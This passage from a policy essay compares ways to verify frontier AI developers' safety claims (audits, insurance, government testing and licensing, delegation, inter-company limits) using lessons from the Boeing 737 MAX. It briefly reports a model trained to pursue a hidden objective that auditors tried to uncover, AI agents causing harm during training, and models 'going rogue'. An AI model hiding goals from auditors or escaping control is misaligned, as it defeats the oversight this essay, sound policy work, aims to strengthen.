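Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors with deep access to confidential information verify a company's safety claims. The auditors would also examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally, because a model can pass every test and still do harm if the company is badly run.

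Brundage and colleagues propose giving each audit an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which indicates how much confidence it deserves. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 involves more non-public information and a broader look at the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

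An AI system can be called "audited" even if the auditor relied on the developer's description of it, as at AAL-1 on the scale. The FAA likewise relied in practice on Boeing's description of MCAS, although it could legally demand almost any document about the MAX. The scale also implies that no auditor can yet promise to catch an AI company that sets out to mislead it.

An audit of this kind would influence companies through insurers, investors and customers who read the results, and through governments that made audits a condition of buying AI, but it blocks nothing by itself. Brundage and colleagues treat auditors' dependence on their clients as an urgent problem. They want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, and research into other ways of paying auditors. A nonprofit "auditor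 of auditors", whose standards would need government approval, could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

### Insurance in place of hired auditors

The *AI Frontiers* essay argues that licensed verifiers are basically flawed because the developer typically selects and pays them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge careless developers more. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a verifier that misjudges a model is immune from most lawsuits.

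How well this works depends on how much the insurer stands to lose. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy pays out at most $1 billion:

- expected damage to everyone: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year
- expected cost to the insurer: 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

With these invented numbers, the insurer's incentive to prevent the disaster is about one hundredth of the public's. Insurers generally cap their losses, so their incentive is strongest for moderate accidents and weakest for the worst ones. They also set prices from past claims, and no AI catastrophe has produced any. A developer would still choose its insurer, and insurers compete for customers too, though one that cut its price to win business would bear some of the consequences.

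Insurance seems better as an addition to other checks than as a replacement for them. If a company can't persuade any insurer to cover it, the public learns something about its risks. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to clarify which AI risks ordinary policies cover.

### Government testers and government licences

Government staff already test some models by agreement. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up further voluntary reviews. In it, the president asked some companies to give the government 30 days with a frontier model before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. That is far longer than the few days some private testers now get, but a company can decline.

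OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law that week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, explains that OpenAI wants to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing federal testing body. The blueprint would also turn several state laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. A single expert tester would spare developers from differing rules, but everyone would then rely on one office, as the European regulator largely relied on the FAA in approving the MAX in 2017.

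A licence would go further by keeping a model off the market until an official approved it, which makes it the closest of these proposals to a type certificate. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal to give this power to the Energy Department, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Within 360 days the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight based on the test results.

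Another House bill would give the government explicit power to shut down models that go rogue, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill's supporters had just learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The same account mentions recent White House clampdowns on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over security risks, so the executive branch evidently has some leverage already. A statute would make that leverage more predictable and give developers a clearer way to contest it.

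### Company employees who act for the regulator

No current bill seems to propose FAA-style delegation for AI, but a licensing agency could easily end up with it. If the agency had too few engineers to examine every model, it would face the same pressure to delegate that the FAA faced in the 1950s. The developer would nominate members of its safety staff, and the agency would approve each of them. These employees would sign findings on the agency's behalf while the developer paid their salaries, and the agency would keep novel or critical questions for itself.

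Delegates inside a developer would know the models better than any outsider, and they could monitor training, during which AI agents have already done harm. They could also cite their public duty when a manager wanted a quick approval. But delegation works only when the regulator can tell a good finding from a bad one. The FAA struggled to do that after decades of certifying aircraft, and an AI agency would start with much less experience. A new agency would be wiser to build its own expertise first and delegate later, if at all.

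### Agreements between companies and between governments

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction.

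A numerical trigger has an advantage over the MAX arrangement, because nobody can avoid it by describing a system as a minor revision. An outsider with some unpublished text could also check the figure easily. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without improving its prediction of text. The reported proposal also leaves open who would judge the safeguards, which was the central question in the MAX case. If the developers judged their own safeguards or each other's, the agreement would give them a common schedule for self-assessment but no independent checker.

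The same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said Britain would pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact has no published mechanism yet, so it is unclear who would appoint the checkers or what they could see.

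When Europe's regulator approved the MAX, it looked mainly at what the FAA and Boeing thought important. If countries accept each other's checks on AI models, each should therefore keep the right to see the underlying analysis and to examine matters nobody has pointed out to it.

### The proposals against the five conditions

The grades below assume that each scheme works as its backers intend. The Manchester Compact is not graded because it has too little detail.

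| Proposal | Independent of the developer | Sees the analysis | Enough experts | Can speak without reprisal | Regulator decides what is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Private audits at AAL-2 | Partly | Mostly | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly | Unclear | Doubtful | No | No |
| Government testing by agreement | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
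| Government licensing | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Partly | Yes |
| Delegates, as at Boeing | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Limits agreed between developers | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |

Government testing is rated only "partly" independent because its staff take no money from developers but still need an invitation to test. The main problem with the private schemes is that developers pay the verifiers' fees. Developers could instead pay into a fund from which the regulator hires and assigns the verifiers. This would build on the registration fee that the FRONTIER Act bill already charges large developers.

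The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier's communication with the government much better than it protects the developer's staff from reprisals. Under the July bill, any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, so ARI's complaint that whistleblowers had no way to report violations is slightly too strong. But the Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports and could ignore the public's, and nothing in the bill's summary protects an employee who reports from being fired. The people most likely to notice a problem first would therefore have less protection than Boeing's staff have had since 2020. Licensing is rated only "partly" on reprisals because Senate staff found that the FAA had retaliated against its own employees for reporting safety problems.

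Most of the proposals are weakest in the last column. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary writes the criteria for a "substantial modification", which triggers a new public report, and the developer applies them. This is better than California's approach, which leaves more to the developer, but MCAS escaped close review in roughly the same way. The FAA also had criteria for novelty, and Boeing's description determined whether anyone applied them. The verifier partly remedies this because it sees the records and can challenge the developer's label, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

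### Objections and replies

The shortage of experts is a serious objection to any scheme that needs outsiders to understand frontier models. But a few good engineers could accomplish a lot, because the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier covers very few companies. Thirty specialists for each of six developers would be 180 people, somewhat more than the technical staff Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025.

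The harder problem is staffing the regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives the new office no budget, no special hiring authority and very little power to charge fees. The office also has to write its main rules within 180 days. A regulator that can't follow its verifiers' reasoning would be in the same position as the FAA was with Boeing, but one step further from the company being checked. Congress could fix this with more funding, but it was slow to do so for the FAA.

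Developers also worry that more checkers mean more chances for a leak of model weights or research secrets. The FRONTIER Act lets developers restrict copying and note-taking by compliance auditors and require the auditors to work on the premises. For verifiers, the precautions must be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access. This disclosure rule is a good one, since a reader of the MAX's approvals had no way of knowing what the FAA hadn't seen. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system analyse it and pass on the results.

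Delay is a fair objection to licensing, because a slow agency would hold up every model. The FAA's certification of the 737-7 took more than eight years from its first flight, although the crashes account for much of that. The objection is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't require approval before release. The bill may even be too slow for its purpose. If the Under Secretary takes the full 180 days to write the rules and the first verifier is licensed immediately afterwards, developers would still have a year to hire one, so compulsory verification would start about 18 months after the bill became law at the earliest.

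Critics fear that the AI industry would capture private verifiers, as Boeing's commercial interests influenced its representatives. Giving the work to government officials wouldn't remove the risk, because Senate staff found that FAA managers favoured the companies they regulated. The more practical safeguard is to have several parties who can expose each other's failures. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the verifiers' reports and having Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers are independent.

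Antitrust law is mainly a risk for agreements among the companies themselves. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Companies that each obey the same law take much less antitrust risk than companies that agree among themselves to hold back, which is a further reason to prefer government rules.

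### Trials so far

In the most informative trial of auditing, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams that didn't know the goal to investigate (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three teams found it. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The trial covered only one model and four teams, and the teams knew it was an exercise, so it doesn't establish a 75 percent success rate. But it suggests that access matters a great deal, and most outside testers today have access closer to the fourth team's.

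METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports tested auditing on real claims. The reviews were strong on access and candour but weak on independence, because Anthropic could have refused them, and on timing, because the later one came out almost four months after the date it covered. A licence under the FRONTIER Act would address Anthropic's ability to refuse, and the six-monthly deadline would help a little with timing.

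Governments have barely begun to test licensed verification. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a multi-year pilot that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them. The legislature enacted the pilot in spring 2026, and no results seem to have come out yet. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't affect the pilot, which seems to offer companies an advantage rather than impose a duty.
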